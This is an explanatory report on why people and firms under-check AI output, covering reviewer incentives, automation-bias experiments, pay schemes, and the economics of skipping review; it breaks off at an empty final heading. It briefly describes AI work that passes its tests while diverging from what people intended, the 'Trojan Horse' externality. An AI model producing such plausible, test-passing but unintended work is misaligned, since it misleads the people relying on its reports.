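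In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that people made less effort when the AI was confident. This may have been reasonable, because the best policy the researchers found let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. But that policy depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy, and Deloitte's invented references were presented as confidently as the genuine ones.

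### Doing the work, delegating it, or delegating and checking

Many workers can also decide whether to use the AI at all. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to the AI unchecked, or hand it over and check the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task. She weighs her own stake in success and failure against her effort. Her employer, who usually has more at stake, bears the consequences of her choice.

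Their main example shows how abruptly a worker's behaviour can change. She gains 8 units if the task succeeds and loses 6 if it fails, so each percentage point of success is worth 0.14 units to her. She gets the task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. If she can't spot the AI's errors, delegating the task lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, which are worth 1.4 units. She will do the task herself if it takes less than 1.4 units of effort and delegate it if it takes more. A worker who needs 1.3 units of effort will therefore succeed 75% of the time, while a nearly identical worker who needs 1.5 will succeed only 65% of the time.

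If the AI then improves from 65% to 70%, delegating means giving up only 0.7 units. That is less than the 1 unit of effort one worker needs to do the task, so she hands it to the AI instead of doing it herself as before. Her success rate falls from 75% to 70% because the AI got better. She has judged the AI's quality correctly and is better off, but her employer is worse off.

People who are good at spotting errors can gain from AI. When the best checker in the example finds the task laborious, she delegates it, checks the result and succeeds about 78% of the time. Huang and colleagues conclude that AI widens the gap between good and poor checkers, and that training people to check usually improves their work more efficiently than training them to do the task faster.

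The worker's gain from checking is her own stake multiplied by the AI's error rate, so that rate has the same effect here as in Bastani and Cachon's problem. If the other numbers in the example stay the same, even the best checker won't check an AI system that errs less than about 5% of the time.

Huang and colleagues then let the employer see how much effort a worker puts into checking and pay her for it directly. More workers check, and fewer do worse work than they did without AI. This works because the payment isn't multiplied by the error rate. In the earlier formula, a dollar covers a dollar's worth of checking effort whether the AI errs once in ten cases or once in ten thousand. But effort is hard to observe, and software logs don't reveal it.

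The jumps are sudden partly because the basic model is simplified so that if delegating one task is worthwhile, delegating all of them is too. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises as the worker delegates more, some workers delegate only part of the time and the change is more gradual. Some still delegate more than is good for their employer.

Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate the model's quantities from real data, using one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 findings in 17 cases. With AI, the clinician took about a third less time and matched them in 15. The AI's own readings matched in 14 cases. The difference of two cases could easily be chance, though it looks like too much delegation, and Huang and colleagues don't present it as a test of their theory.

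### What reviewers believe about the AI

The calculations so far assume that the reviewer knows how often the AI errs, but in practice her behaviour depends on how often she believes it errs. If a system errs 1% of the time and she thinks it errs 0.1%, she will want 1,000 dollars per correct output instead of 100. If she thinks it errs 10% of the time, 10 dollars will be enough.

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker who divides limited time among projects and may misjudge the AI she uses. If she judges it correctly, a better system always increases the amount of successful work, because she can safely spend less time on each project and take on more. If she overrates it, she cuts her effort too far, and over some range a better system leads to less successful work. If she underrates it, successful work still increases as the system gets better,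 but more slowly.

The employer may even profit when a worker underrates the AI. In Qi and Wang's model, the firm pays for the AI on each project and the worker doesn't, so she tends to take on too many projects and give each too little care. Underrating the AI partly corrects this. An employer who told its reviewers exactly how good the AI is might therefore get less checking than it wanted. Reviewers may not find out on their own either, since someone who has stopped checking sees few of the errors that would change her mind.

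Her ability to catch errors may also decline. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research on AI that gives people direct answers. People came to rely on it more over time, and when it later gave wrong guidance, they were less able to detect even obvious errors. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) likewise finds that more AI assistance can lower productivity in a model that includes the effect of AI on workers' skills. If the error rate fell from 1% to 0.1% while the reviewer's catch rate fell from 90% to 60%, the reward needed would rise from 111 dollars to 1,667.

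### Professional pride, reputation and keeping the job

Professional pride, as well as pay, can lead people to check. Knowledge at Wharton's summary concludes that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but that depends on what a reviewer takes pride in. Suppose she would give 50 dollars to avoid letting an error through. If each check costs her a dollar, that motive keeps her checking only while the AI errs at least 2% of the time. But if she would give more than a dollar each time to avoid signing something she hasn't read, she will check however rarely the AI fails. The formula gives no reason to expect this second kind of pride to weaken as AI improves, though it might fade after thousands of checks that find nothing.

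Professionals don't always correct AI. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's answer that deserved 8 out of 10 but had received 5. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that AI had. *젊고 똑똑할수록 AI에 더 잘 낚인다?*, 장's Korean newspaper article on the trial, reports that the teachers' own grades were 22% further from the correct one when they believed the 5 came from AI. Teachers under 51 and those with postgraduate degrees were especially likely to accept it. When the grade was too generous, its stated source made little difference. The trial did not vary how often the AI erred, so its results concern trust more than the effort of checking.

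Limited liability can keep a contract from imposing a large enough penalty for a missed error, but reputation can impose one, because the damage may cost a professional far more than a day's pay. At an error rate of 0.1%, the risk of losing 1,000 dollars in future earnings justifies a check that costs one dollar, and a doctor or auditor may have much more to lose. But this works only if other people blame her for the error. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* describes a Wharton survey of more than 1,000 business leaders in which only about a quarter would hold the employee who used the AI responsible. Similar shares named that employee's manager and the company's risk team. A reviewer with a one-in-four chance of being blamed would have to face a loss of 4,000 dollars to have the same incentive to check.

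The prospect of losing a long-term job can also keep a reviewer checking. Suppose the employer pays her 1.25 dollars a case, which is 25 cents more than the effort of a check, and dismisses her if she misses an error. If she could do no better elsewhere and her checks are perfect, a job with 4,000 cases still to come is worth 1,000 dollars to her, just enough to keep her checking at an error rate of 0.1%. This costs the employer 1.25 dollars a case instead of 1,000. But the employer has to find out about missed errors. If only one in ten came to light, the job would have to be worth ten times as much.

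The paradox therefore applies most strongly to people who check AI work one task at a time for clients they may never work for again, as in some of the paid data labelling that Yin and colleagues use as their main example. It applies less to an employee who expects to stay for years, if her employer eventually learns which of her approvals were wrong.

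## Do people check AI more carefully when they are paid or answerable for being right?

People often do check more carefully, but their accuracy has mostly improved only slightly, and in one of the most realistic experiments it did not improve overall. Rewards and penalties seem to affect how often people accept an AI system's answer far more than how often they are right.

### When accepting worse advice is rational

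Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, consider a person who sees an AI system's answer and can either accept it or work out her own. She gains γ if the final answer is right and loses β if it is wrong, and working it out costs her effort worth λ. If the AI is right with probability P_AI and she is right with probability P_H, she does best to accept the AI's answer whenever

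P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

Suppose she gains 6 dollars for a right answer, loses 4 for a wrong one, and spends a dollar's worth of effort on deciding for herself. The last term is then 1/10. If she is right 90% of the time on her own, she will accept the answers of an AI that is right only 80% of the time. She saves a dollar's worth of effort and gives up ten percentage points of accuracy, worth a dollar to her but possibly much more to her employer.

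Higher stakes shrink this gap, but it disappears only if deciding for herself takes no effort. Holstein and colleagues add a bonus, θ, for each answer she works out herself and gets right. A bonus of λ/P_H, or 1.11 dollars in this example, exactly cancels the effect of effort. A larger bonus would lead her to ignore the AI in some cases where it is more accurate than she is. To set the right bonus, an employer would have to know how much effort each case takes and how likely she is to answer correctly, but it can observe neither.

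### Why people gamed the fixed bonus

Holstein and colleagues tested the idea on 180 paid participants recruited through the research website Prolific. Each had five minutes to identify the objects in up to 30 distorted photographs. They saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or opened another screen to choose their own. The AI was usually more accurate than people on a third of the photographs, usually less accurate on another third, and about equally accurate on the rest.

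The researchers assigned 60 people at random to each of three pay schemes. In the baseline scheme, every correct answer earned 6 pence. With the fixed bonus, a correct answer earned 3 pence, plus another 3 if the participant had chosen it herself. With the targeted bonus, a correct answer also earned 3 pence, plus another 6 if the participant had chosen it herself and the AI's confidence on that photograph was low. Nobody could earn more than £1.80 under any scheme.

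| | Baseline | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct, all photographs | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct, where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Correct, where the AI usually beats people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Photographs finished, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The fixed bonus cut outright acceptance by three quarters without making people more accurate. It rewarded them for opening the second screen, whether or not they then thought for themselves. Someone who believed the AI was right could open that screen, enter the AI's answer and earn 6 pence instead of 3. Under the fixed bonus, people chose to decide for themselves and then gave the AI's answer 45% of the time, compared with 17% in the baseline group. Some of these answers were honest agreement, which the rate doesn't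 distinguish from copying, but several participants described copying the AI's answer for the money.

Copying was less common with the targeted bonus (32%), presumably because an answer is less worth copying when the AI's confidence in it is low. People accepted the AI's answer on 45% of the photographs without a bonus and 10% of those with one, so they responded to the bonus as the researchers intended.

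The effects on accuracy are less certain than Holstein and colleagues suggest. Across all photographs, the targeted bonus raised accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations and the fixed bonus lowered it by 0.10. They report both differences as highly significant, but their test statistics are what you would expect from groups of several thousand people. Each group had 60, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. Even the seven-point gain where people usually beat the AI (0.25 standard deviations) might be. The fall in acceptance, at 1.3 to 1.6 standard deviations, is far too large to be due to chance.

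The targeted bonus also slowed people down, partly because they found the task more mentally demanding. Multiplying the number of photographs they finished by their accuracy gives roughly 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 in the baseline group and 17.0 with the fixed bonus. An employer would want the extra care only if wrong answers were considerably worse than unfinished ones.

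### A large bonus with little effect

A larger bonus did even less in a Google DeepMind study. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked paid raters whether sentences written by Google's chatbot were factually accurate. Some raters worked alone, using web search. Others also saw an AI fact-checker's search results and quoted evidence, and some of these raters saw its reasoning and verdict too. The main comparison covers 280 sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence was lowest and it was right only 60.5% of the time.

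In the bonus version, raters who judged at least six sentences and got 80% of them right received an extra payment equal to their hourly rate. Raters with no AI help were right 67.3% of the time without the bonus and 68.9% with it. Those who saw the search results and evidence were right 73.3% of the time without the bonus and 72.4% with it, and those who also saw the verdict were slightly less accurate with the bonus too. All of these differences are small enough to be chance, although the bonus did make raters spend longer on each sentence.

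The bonus may have helped only unaided raters, and only on the sentences that the AI fact-checker got wrong, which were also harder for people. Their accuracy on those sentences was about 61% without a bonus and 67% with one, a difference that is only just statistically significant. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict showed no sign of such a benefit, and their over-reliance on the AI was no lower with a bonus. Their odds of being right on those sentences were less than half those of unaided raters when nobody had a bonus, and only a third when both groups had one.

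The prize was attainable. Someone who rates 36 sentences, about the average in the study, and has a 70% chance of getting each one right has an 11% chance of reaching the 80% mark. With a 75% chance of getting each one right, that rises to 29%. Improving from 70% to 75% would therefore have been worth almost a fifth of an hour's pay on average.

A likelier explanation is that these raters had little reason to be careless, so a bonus could do little to make them more careful. Jain and colleagues paid them by the hour, asked them to put quality before quantity and explained why the work mattered. The people labelling photographs, by contrast, worked against a five-minute clock and earned money for each correct answer, so they had a reason to hurry: time spent thinking about one answer left less time to earn money from others.

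Extra effort may also do little for someone who has just read a plausible argument for the wrong answer, supported by genuine quotations. Changing what the raters saw helped more than offering them a bonus. Showing them the evidence without the verdict raised accuracy by six points, with no bonus. Still, a typical group had only about 70 raters, so the study could have missed a gain of a few points from the bonus. The raters with both AI help and a bonus also took part a week later than those without a bonus.

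### Stakes and saying "I don't know"

Reviewers can sometimes decline to decide. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon. The researchers chose questions that their AI tool nearly always got wrong, so that relying on it could not be a sensible way to save effort.

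In the two experiments without money at stake, access to the AI cut the share of "I don't know" answers from 36% to 6% in one and from 44% to 3% in the other. The other three experiments also varied the stakes. Half the participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by saying they didn't know.

| Share of questions answered correctly | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
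|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| AI on request, with a reminder of the stakes at every question | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| AI answer always shown, with the same reminder | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

With AI available, stakes raised the share of correct answers by five to seven percentage points, partly because people consulted the AI less. In the experiment with reminders and AI on request, they asked for its answer on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. But people with both AI and stakes still gave only a little over half as many correct answers as people with stakes and no AI. They also rarely answered "I don't know". In the same experiment, stakes raised the share of those answers from 2% to 8% with AI and from 32% to 41% without it.

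This behaviour cost people money. Under the experiment's payment rule, a guess is worth making only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. In the experiment with reminders and AI on request, people with AI and money at stake got 16% of the questions right and 76% wrong, an average loss of 6 cents a question, compared with half a cent for people without AI. Anyone could have avoided losing money by answering "I don't know" six times.

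Their confidence helps explain why they didn't. In the one experiment that measured it, people with AI and stakes rated their confidence at 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 38 for people with stakes and no AI. Someone who really had a 74% chance of being right would gain almost 5 cents on average by answering, so a penalty for errors does little to deter people who believe their chances are that good.

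Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately chose a weak AI model that was almost always wrong. This is an extreme case, and they did not test whether people stop answering "I don't know" as readily when the AI is usually right. The stronger models they tried, including GPT-5.5, often got these questions right, although all of them failed on the hardest.

### Knowing what counts as right

People may also miss a bonus because nobody has told them clearly what counts as a right answer. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) studied this without AI advice in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*. They asked 307 people to label 100 photographs of building entrances as barrier-free for a wheelchair user or not. One group received detailed rules, for example that a doorstep may be at most 2 cm high and that a ramp must have a handrail. A second group received a less complete version, and a third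 received only the general standard that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Half of each group could earn £3 on top of a base payment of £4.50 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen labels were correct.

Accuracy was 85.6% with the full rules, 76.8% with the incomplete ones and 74.9% with the general standard. The bonus made much less difference. People who could earn it were right 80.1% of the time, and the others 78.2%. It had a statistically significant effect only among people with the full rules, who reached 86.7% with the bonus. They also spent longer on each photograph because of the bonus, 3.14 seconds instead of 2.47.

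The comparison somewhat favors the rules, because the researchers used those same rules to decide which answers were correct. Someone who had read only the general standard could be marked wrong over a missing handrail, even though nobody had told her that handrails mattered and she could not have learned it by looking harder at the photograph. But reviewers at work can be in the same position. If an insurer has never settled which AI-drafted claim decisions are acceptable, paying its reviewers for accuracy mostly rewards them for guessing what the auditor thinks.

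### Pilots and autopilots

Psychologists studied these questions in aviation long before chatbots existed. They used the term "automation bias" for the habit of relying on an automated aid instead of checking carefully. It can lead to omission errors, where people miss a problem because the aid didn't report it, and commission errors, where they follow the aid even though better information contradicts it.

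In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes a simulated flight task with 80 students. Half had an automated aid that was right 94% of the time. The researchers told them that the aid could fail but that their gauges were always accurate. The aid failed to report six events, and students with it missed 2.4 of these on average, while students without it missed 0.2. On another six occasions, the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, and students followed it 3.9 times on average. Nearly a quarter followed it all six times. The aid still helped overall, since students with it responded correctly to 89 of 100 events and those without it to 84.

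Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in a 2000 experiment that holding people accountable for accuracy reduced over-reliance on automated aids and the resulting commission errors, according to a summary by Marcoccia and colleagues. This agrees with Lerner and Tetlock's conclusions about accountability. A later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, found a similar benefit. In it, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were held accountable for their performance.

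Professional pilots behaved differently. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly airline-type flights in a simulator. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but those who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation.

Perhaps the pilots already took responsibility for the aircraft, so an experimenter's instructions added little, whereas students in a laboratory start with almost no responsibility. The researchers found the link between feeling accountable and double-checking only when they looked back through their data. It doesn't show that feeling accountable made pilots check more, because conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more.

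### Did the recruiters fall asleep?

In the best-known experiment with professionals, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters for an hour each to judge from 44 job applications which candidates were good at mathematics. He had the candidates' real test scores, so he could check every decision. He randomly assigned each recruiter to work without AI or with an AI that was about 75% accurate, about 85% accurate, or practically perfect, and told those with an AI how accurate it was.

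Recruiters working alone spent 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds longer, and those with the 85% AI spent slightly less than 20 seconds. Harvard's HBS AI Institute presents the experiment as a warning that people stop thinking when AI seems too good.

Collins, a writer on behavioural science, draws a different conclusion from the accuracy figures. Recruiters were right 72.3% of the time alone, about 75.4% with the worse AI and about 74.4% with the better one. The one-point gap between the two AI groups could easily be chance. It looks clearer on a second measure, which gives more credit for confident right answers, but is still only borderline significant. Recruiters with the better AI would have scored 85% if they had accepted all its answers. They did worse because they kept overruling it, and Collins concludes that firms should remove people from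 simple prediction tasks like this one.

In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters followed about 74% of the better AI's recommendations. Together with the accuracy figures, that implies that roughly seven in ten of their overrides replaced a right recommendation with a wrong one. Recruiters with the worse AI followed it about 53% of the time, and their overrides helped about as often as they hurt. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time, but following its recommendations more often would have improved their results.

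Collins also points out that, besides giving different percentages, the instructions said the better AI had performed "very well" and the worse one only "well". That wording may have affected how hard people tried. He expects a repeat of the experiment to find the differences in time and effort again, but doubts it would find the difference in accuracy.

All of the recruiters could earn a bonus of up to 20 dollars for accuracy, on top of an hourly wage that averaged about 40 dollars. Even with this bonus, they didn't learn when to trust the better AI. Dell'Acqua didn't vary the bonus, so his experiment can't show whether it kept anyone attentive.

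### Salaried reviewers

All of these experiments differ from reviewing AI output for months as an employee of a hospital or bank. The sessions lasted from a few minutes to a few hours, and the money ranged from pennies to 20 dollars. Salaried reviewers usually earn nothing extra for a correct decision, so γ in the acceptance rule is close to zero, which leaves β, the reviewer's personal loss from a wrong decision.

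The cost of a wrong decision to a reviewer depends heavily on whether anyone traces the error back to her. Suppose a traced error would do 2,000 dollars of damage to her career, but her employer traces only one in a hundred. A wrong decision then costs her 20 dollars on average. If deciding a case herself takes 10 dollars' worth of effort, then under the rule she should accept the AI's answer even if it is almost 50 percentage points less accurate than her own. If the employer traced every error, she should accept the AI's answer only if it were less than half a point less accurate. Holstein and colleagues find this problem especially worrying in medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation, where caseloads are heavy. They also warn that bonuses are harder to introduce where people have fixed salaries or where outcomes take a long time to appear.

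Most of the experiments also used AI that made mistakes often. Checking is harder to sustain as errors get rarer, so bonuses like the ones in these studies would barely work with more reliable AI. Laux and colleagues offered a bonus for getting at least eight of ten sampled cases right. If an AI errs 1% of the time, a reviewer who approves everything unread has a 99.99% chance of earning that bonus.

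Long experience might help more than money. On the 280 difficult sentences, Google DeepMind's unaided raters improved from 67.3% to 74.1% between two rounds of the study, without any bonus, though the two groups were not exactly the same people and some had practised on similar tasks for other teams. By the later round, however, showing raters the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. Practised reviewers may therefore do better if they judge each sentence before seeing the AI's verdict. None of these studies ran long enough with rare enough errors to show whether boredom would eventually reverse the gains from practice.

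The pilots are probably the closest match to salaried reviewers, since they were experienced and used generally reliable automation. Their results suggest that an employer shouldn't expect much change from just announcing that reviewers will answer for accuracy. Reviewers who already feel responsible may be checking anyway, and the experiment doesn't show how to make the others feel responsible.

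## Why can it pay a firm to check less than it should?

A firm that uses AI pays the whole cost of checking the AI's work, but other people may suffer much of the harm when an error gets through. The firm can therefore profit by dropping checks that prevent more harm than they cost. Even a firm that bears all the harm may accept careless work, because paying workers enough to keep them careful can cost more than their mistakes would.

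### The margin on a ten-dollar report

Suppose a firm sells a report for 10 dollars. The AI that drafts it costs 1 dollar and an employee's review costs 3, which leaves the firm 6 dollars, a margin of 60%. If the firm drops the review, it keeps 9 dollars and the margin rises to 90%.

Suppose also that the AI makes a serious error in 2% of reports, that review catches 80% of these errors, and that each error that gets through does 400 dollars of damage. Review then prevents

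0.02 × 0.80 × 400 = 6.40 dollars

of damage per report, more than twice what it costs. But the firm gains from it only if it bears more than 3/6.40, or about 47%, of the damage.

| Share of the damage the firm bears | Profit per report with review | Profit per report without review |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6.00 | $9.00 |
| 25% | $5.60 | $7.00 |
| 50% | $5.20 | $5.00 |
| All | $4.40 | $1.00 |

A firm that bears a quarter of the damage earns 1.40 dollars more per report by dropping review, while everyone else loses 4.80 dollars.

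A refund policy hardly changes this. If the firm refunds the $10 price of every faulty report, it still bears only 2.5% of the damage, and review saves it 16 cents per report in refunds. A firm may also refund less than the full price, as Deloitte did when it returned only part of its fee.

As AI makes fewer errors, a firm must bear a larger share of the damage for review to be worth its cost. At an error rate of 1%, review prevents 3.20 dollars of damage per report, so the firm must bear at least about 94% of that damage to gain from reviewing. Below an error rate of about 0.94%, review costs more than the damage it prevents, and the firm is right to drop it. A firm that stops reviewing as its AI improves may be cutting waste or passing costs on to others, and you can't tell which from its profit margin.

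### What review costs in practice

Properly reviewing an AI's draft can easily cost a firm more than producing it. *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks, considers an expert who asks an AI for a draft, reviews it, and does the task herself if she can't get a satisfactory one. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates how much time this could save. An expert takes 404 minutes to do a task alone and 109 minutes to review a draft, while GPT-5, a 2025 model, needed about 4.5 minutes to write one. Even if drafts arrived instantly, an expert who reviewed them all could work at most 3.7 times as fast as before. With GPT-5, she could work between 1.12 and 3.56 times as fast, depending on how many drafts need fixing and how long that takes.

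A firm that used the drafts unread would get its work about 90 times as fast, which shows how strong the temptation to skip review can be. However, the 109 minutes is the time graders took to judge the work, and ordinary review may take more or less.

Better tools can reduce how much output a reviewer has to check. In *The Checking Problem*, the independent researcher Ahuja (2026) ran six kinds of document work from financial services through four AI models. When a tool did not state its confidence, a reviewer had no basis for skipping anything and had to check 100% of its output. When Ahuja had the tools cite their sources and state their confidence, that share fell to 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within 1% in 17 of 20 combinations of model and task.

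If the firm in the example could halve its review in this way and still catch 80% of errors, review would cost about $1.47 a report. The firm would then gain from review even if it bore only 23% of the damage. But this works only if the tool tends to be more confident when it is right. When the tools summarised long documents, their confidence was barely better than chance at separating right statements from wrong ones.

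Employees' own estimates also suggest that reviewing and fixing AI output takes up much of the time AI saves. According to *Measuring the Real Value of AI*, by the software company Workday, rework offsets 37% of that time, or about a week and a half per employee each year. Quartz reports that Workday surveyed 3,200 employees. In a survey by the consulting firm BCG, roughly half or more of respondents said they were spending more time correcting AI output or managing AI.

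TechRadar's *Workers are spending more time correcting AI-generated content than doing actual work* describes a survey of 8,316 people who use AI at work. About a third passed on AI-assisted work without checking it, and 58% said there were no rules for checking it. Some may have skipped the check because of the time it takes, since 39% said checking took longer than doing the work themselves.

Skipping checks can shift work onto people inside a firm as well as outside it. Futurism's *AI Is Turning Workplaces Into Hopeless Gridlock* cites a survey of 1,150 office workers, 40% of whom had come across AI content that looked good but lacked substance. Dealing with it took them 3.4 hours a month. A department that sends out unchecked drafts can report a saving while another department spends time repairing them. All these surveys rely on what people remember or are willing to admit, so they are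 better evidence that the burden is substantial than of its exact size.

### When a firm stops paying for careful work

In the ten-dollar example, the firm skimps on checking because other people bear the damage. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, describe a firm that bears all the damage from its failures and still stops paying for care. They assume that AI reduces the effort needed for passable work more than the effort needed for careful work.

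Suppose successful work is worth 100 to the firm, careful work always succeeds, and passable work succeeds 80% of the time. As before, the firm can't see the worker's effort and can't fine her. She has no better offer.

Before AI, the worker needs 10 to make up for the effort of careful work and 6 for passable work. If she cuts corners, she saves 4 but runs a 20% risk of losing her pay. Her pay for success must therefore be at least 4/0.2 = 20 to keep her careful, which leaves the firm a profit of 100 − 20 = 80. If the firm settled for passable work, it could pay a flat wage of 6 and make 80 − 6 = 74 on average, so it pays for careful work. The worker keeps a surplus of 20 − 10 = 10 after accounting for her effort.

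With AI, the effort of careful work falls to 9 and that of passable work to 3. Cutting corners now saves her 6.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pay that keeps the worker careful | 20 | 30 |
| Firm's profit from careful work | 80 | 70 |
| Firm's profit from passable work | 74 | 77 |
| Job the firm offers | Careful | Passable |
| Worker's surplus in that job | 10 | 0 |

The firm switches to the passable job. Its profit falls from 80 to 77 and the worker's surplus falls from 10 to 0, although AI has made both kinds of work easier. If the firm could see her effort, it could pay her 9 for careful work and make 91.

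A firm that loses money this way may be unable to stop its workers from using AI, and they gain from using it at any given rate of pay. Fahn and colleagues cite a survey in which only about 40% of firms had bought official subscriptions to AI chatbots, while employees at over 90% of the firms surveyed were using personal AI tools for work. A firm that can't prevent this use can only adjust the job to it.

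The result depends on the assumption about effort. If AI instead reduced the effort of careful work from 10 to 6 and that of passable work only from 6 to 5, the firm could get careful work for a wage of 6, and its profit would rise to 94. An AI tool that found the right page of a source for a reviewer might have that effect. Fahn and colleagues support their assumption with studies of writing and customer support, where AI helped weaker workers most. Those studies fit the assumption, but they compare weak and strong workers, while the assumption is about the difference between careless and careful work by the same worker.

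A firm can have reason to keep paying for careful work when workers have better alternatives. If the worker could get 8 elsewhere, the firm would have to pay 11 for passable work and would make only 69 from it, so it would keep paying 30 for careful work and make 70. Fahn and colleagues suggest that unemployment benefits and a strong job market help sustain careful work. Workers' alternatives can also get worse when firms earn less from careful jobs, because firms then advertise fewer of them.

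Their formal model covers people who produce the work themselves, but they argue in their conclusion that the same logic applies to people who check and refine AI drafts. That seems plausible, because approving a fluent draft unread takes almost no effort, while checking it properly still takes a lot.

### Cheap to produce and expensive to verify

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply a similar concern to the whole economy. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) For each task they compare the cost of getting AI to do it with the cost of having a person verify the result. The first cost falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The second is

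c_H = w × t / S,

where w is an expert's wage, t is the time it takes for a mistake to come to light, and S is the expert's accumulated experience. A programmer may learn of a mistake in milliseconds, when the code fails to compile, but an investor may wait years.

In the model, a firm automates a task if AI costs less than a person's wage, and verifies the result if verification costs less than the firm's budget for it. Suppose verification costs $100 and the budget is $150. Doubling computing power halves the cost of producing the output but doesn't change the cost of verifying it. If AI then takes over the junior work that experts learn from, and the next generation has half as much experience, verification costs $200. That exceeds the budget, so the firm keeps producing the output but stops checking it.

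Catalini and colleagues prove that, in this model, enough computing power makes every task cheap enough to automate, while human experience and firms' budgets still limit how much people can verify. They also prove that experience declines if automation removes junior work and nothing replaces it, and that larger budgets, simulated practice and faster feedback increase the share of work that people can verify.

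The proofs are simple, and the conclusions depend mostly on the assumptions. Computing power lowers the cost of doing the work but doesn't appear in the formula for the cost of checking it, so the two costs must diverge. They need not diverge where AI also makes checking cheaper. Catalini and colleagues accept that some results, such as mathematical proofs, are much easier to check than to produce. They are more doubtful about using AI to check AI, because both may miss the same errors, but they assume a large penalty for this rather than estimating one.

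Catalini and colleagues also say that it becomes "privately rational" for firms to deploy unverified work. Their main proofs don't establish this, because they take each firm's verification budget as given. They support the claim with a shorter sketch later in the paper, in which firms choose how much to verify, and they leave the full treatment for a later version. In the sketch, a firm keeps adding checks until the next one costs as much as it saves the firm in liability. If the firm bears only part of the harm, it stops too soon. For example, if each extra check costs steadily more than the last and all are equally useful, a firm that bears half the harm will do half as much checking as would be best for everyone. The same reasoning is behind the 47% threshold, but here it applies to how much a firm checks instead of whether it checks at all.

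The harm that unverified work does to others is what economists call an externality. Catalini and colleagues name this one the "Trojan Horse" externality, because the work passes its tests and looks productive. They write its size as

X = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L.

L is the amount of work AI does, s is the share of it that people verify, and τ measures how closely the AI's behaviour matches what people intended. With 1,000 units of AI work, 60% of it verified and τ at 0.9, the harm, X, is 40. If AI work doubles while people verify the same amount and τ stays at 0.9, the verified share falls to 30% and the harm more than triples, to 140.

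Catalini and colleagues foresee this process ending in a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output rises sharply while people benefit less and less. This prediction is conjecture. They cite the 2021 collapse of Zillow's business of buying homes at prices set by an algorithm, but a few such failures can't show where a whole economy is heading. The case for expecting individual firms to check too little is much stronger, because it depends only on their escaping part of the damage.

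### The savings promised to the police

Like firms, public services have a reason to cut costs. A British government review estimated that fully digitising public services would save more than £45 billion a year, with AI-driven automation as a central part of the plan. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) use the case of policing to argue that general-purpose AI can deliver the automation it promises only to the extent that humans oversee it less.

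They contrast such AI with older police systems, which typically gave a score, such as the likelihood that two photographs show the same person. Testing could establish how often the score was wrong, and an officer could weigh it against what else she knew about the case. A general-purpose system such as ChatGPT instead writes the analysis an officer or analyst would have written. To find an error in it, she must either know the right analysis already, in which case she hardly needed the system, or work it out herself, which is the job the system was meant to do for her.

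Suppose a police officer needs an hour to summarise a set of witness statements, 50 minutes to check an AI summary properly, and 5 minutes to skim it. A force that budgets for skimming expects to save 55 minutes. With proper checking it would save only 10, so the other 45 minutes come from weaker oversight.

But the argument is too strong as a general rule. In the *GDPval* tasks, review took 27% as long as the work. At that rate, the officer could check the summary in about 16 minutes, and the force would still save 44 minutes. Ahuja likewise concludes that AI can be worth using even with full review when checking takes much less work than producing, as when a tool copies fixed fields from a document, but not when checking takes nearly as much work as deciding.

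Relins and Birks are most convincing about omissions in summaries. An officer can check each sentence of a summary against the witness's statement fairly quickly, but she has to read all the statements to learn whether it omits a threat or an alibi. She may also not know which summaries deserve that effort. Relins and Birks point out that a summary that looks like routine paperwork may be what a supervisor later reads when deciding whether someone needs protection. They give no measurements of how long police review takes, so the share of the £45 billion that depends on weaker oversight is unknown. Some of that sum would come from digital services that don't use AI.

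### What can make checking pay

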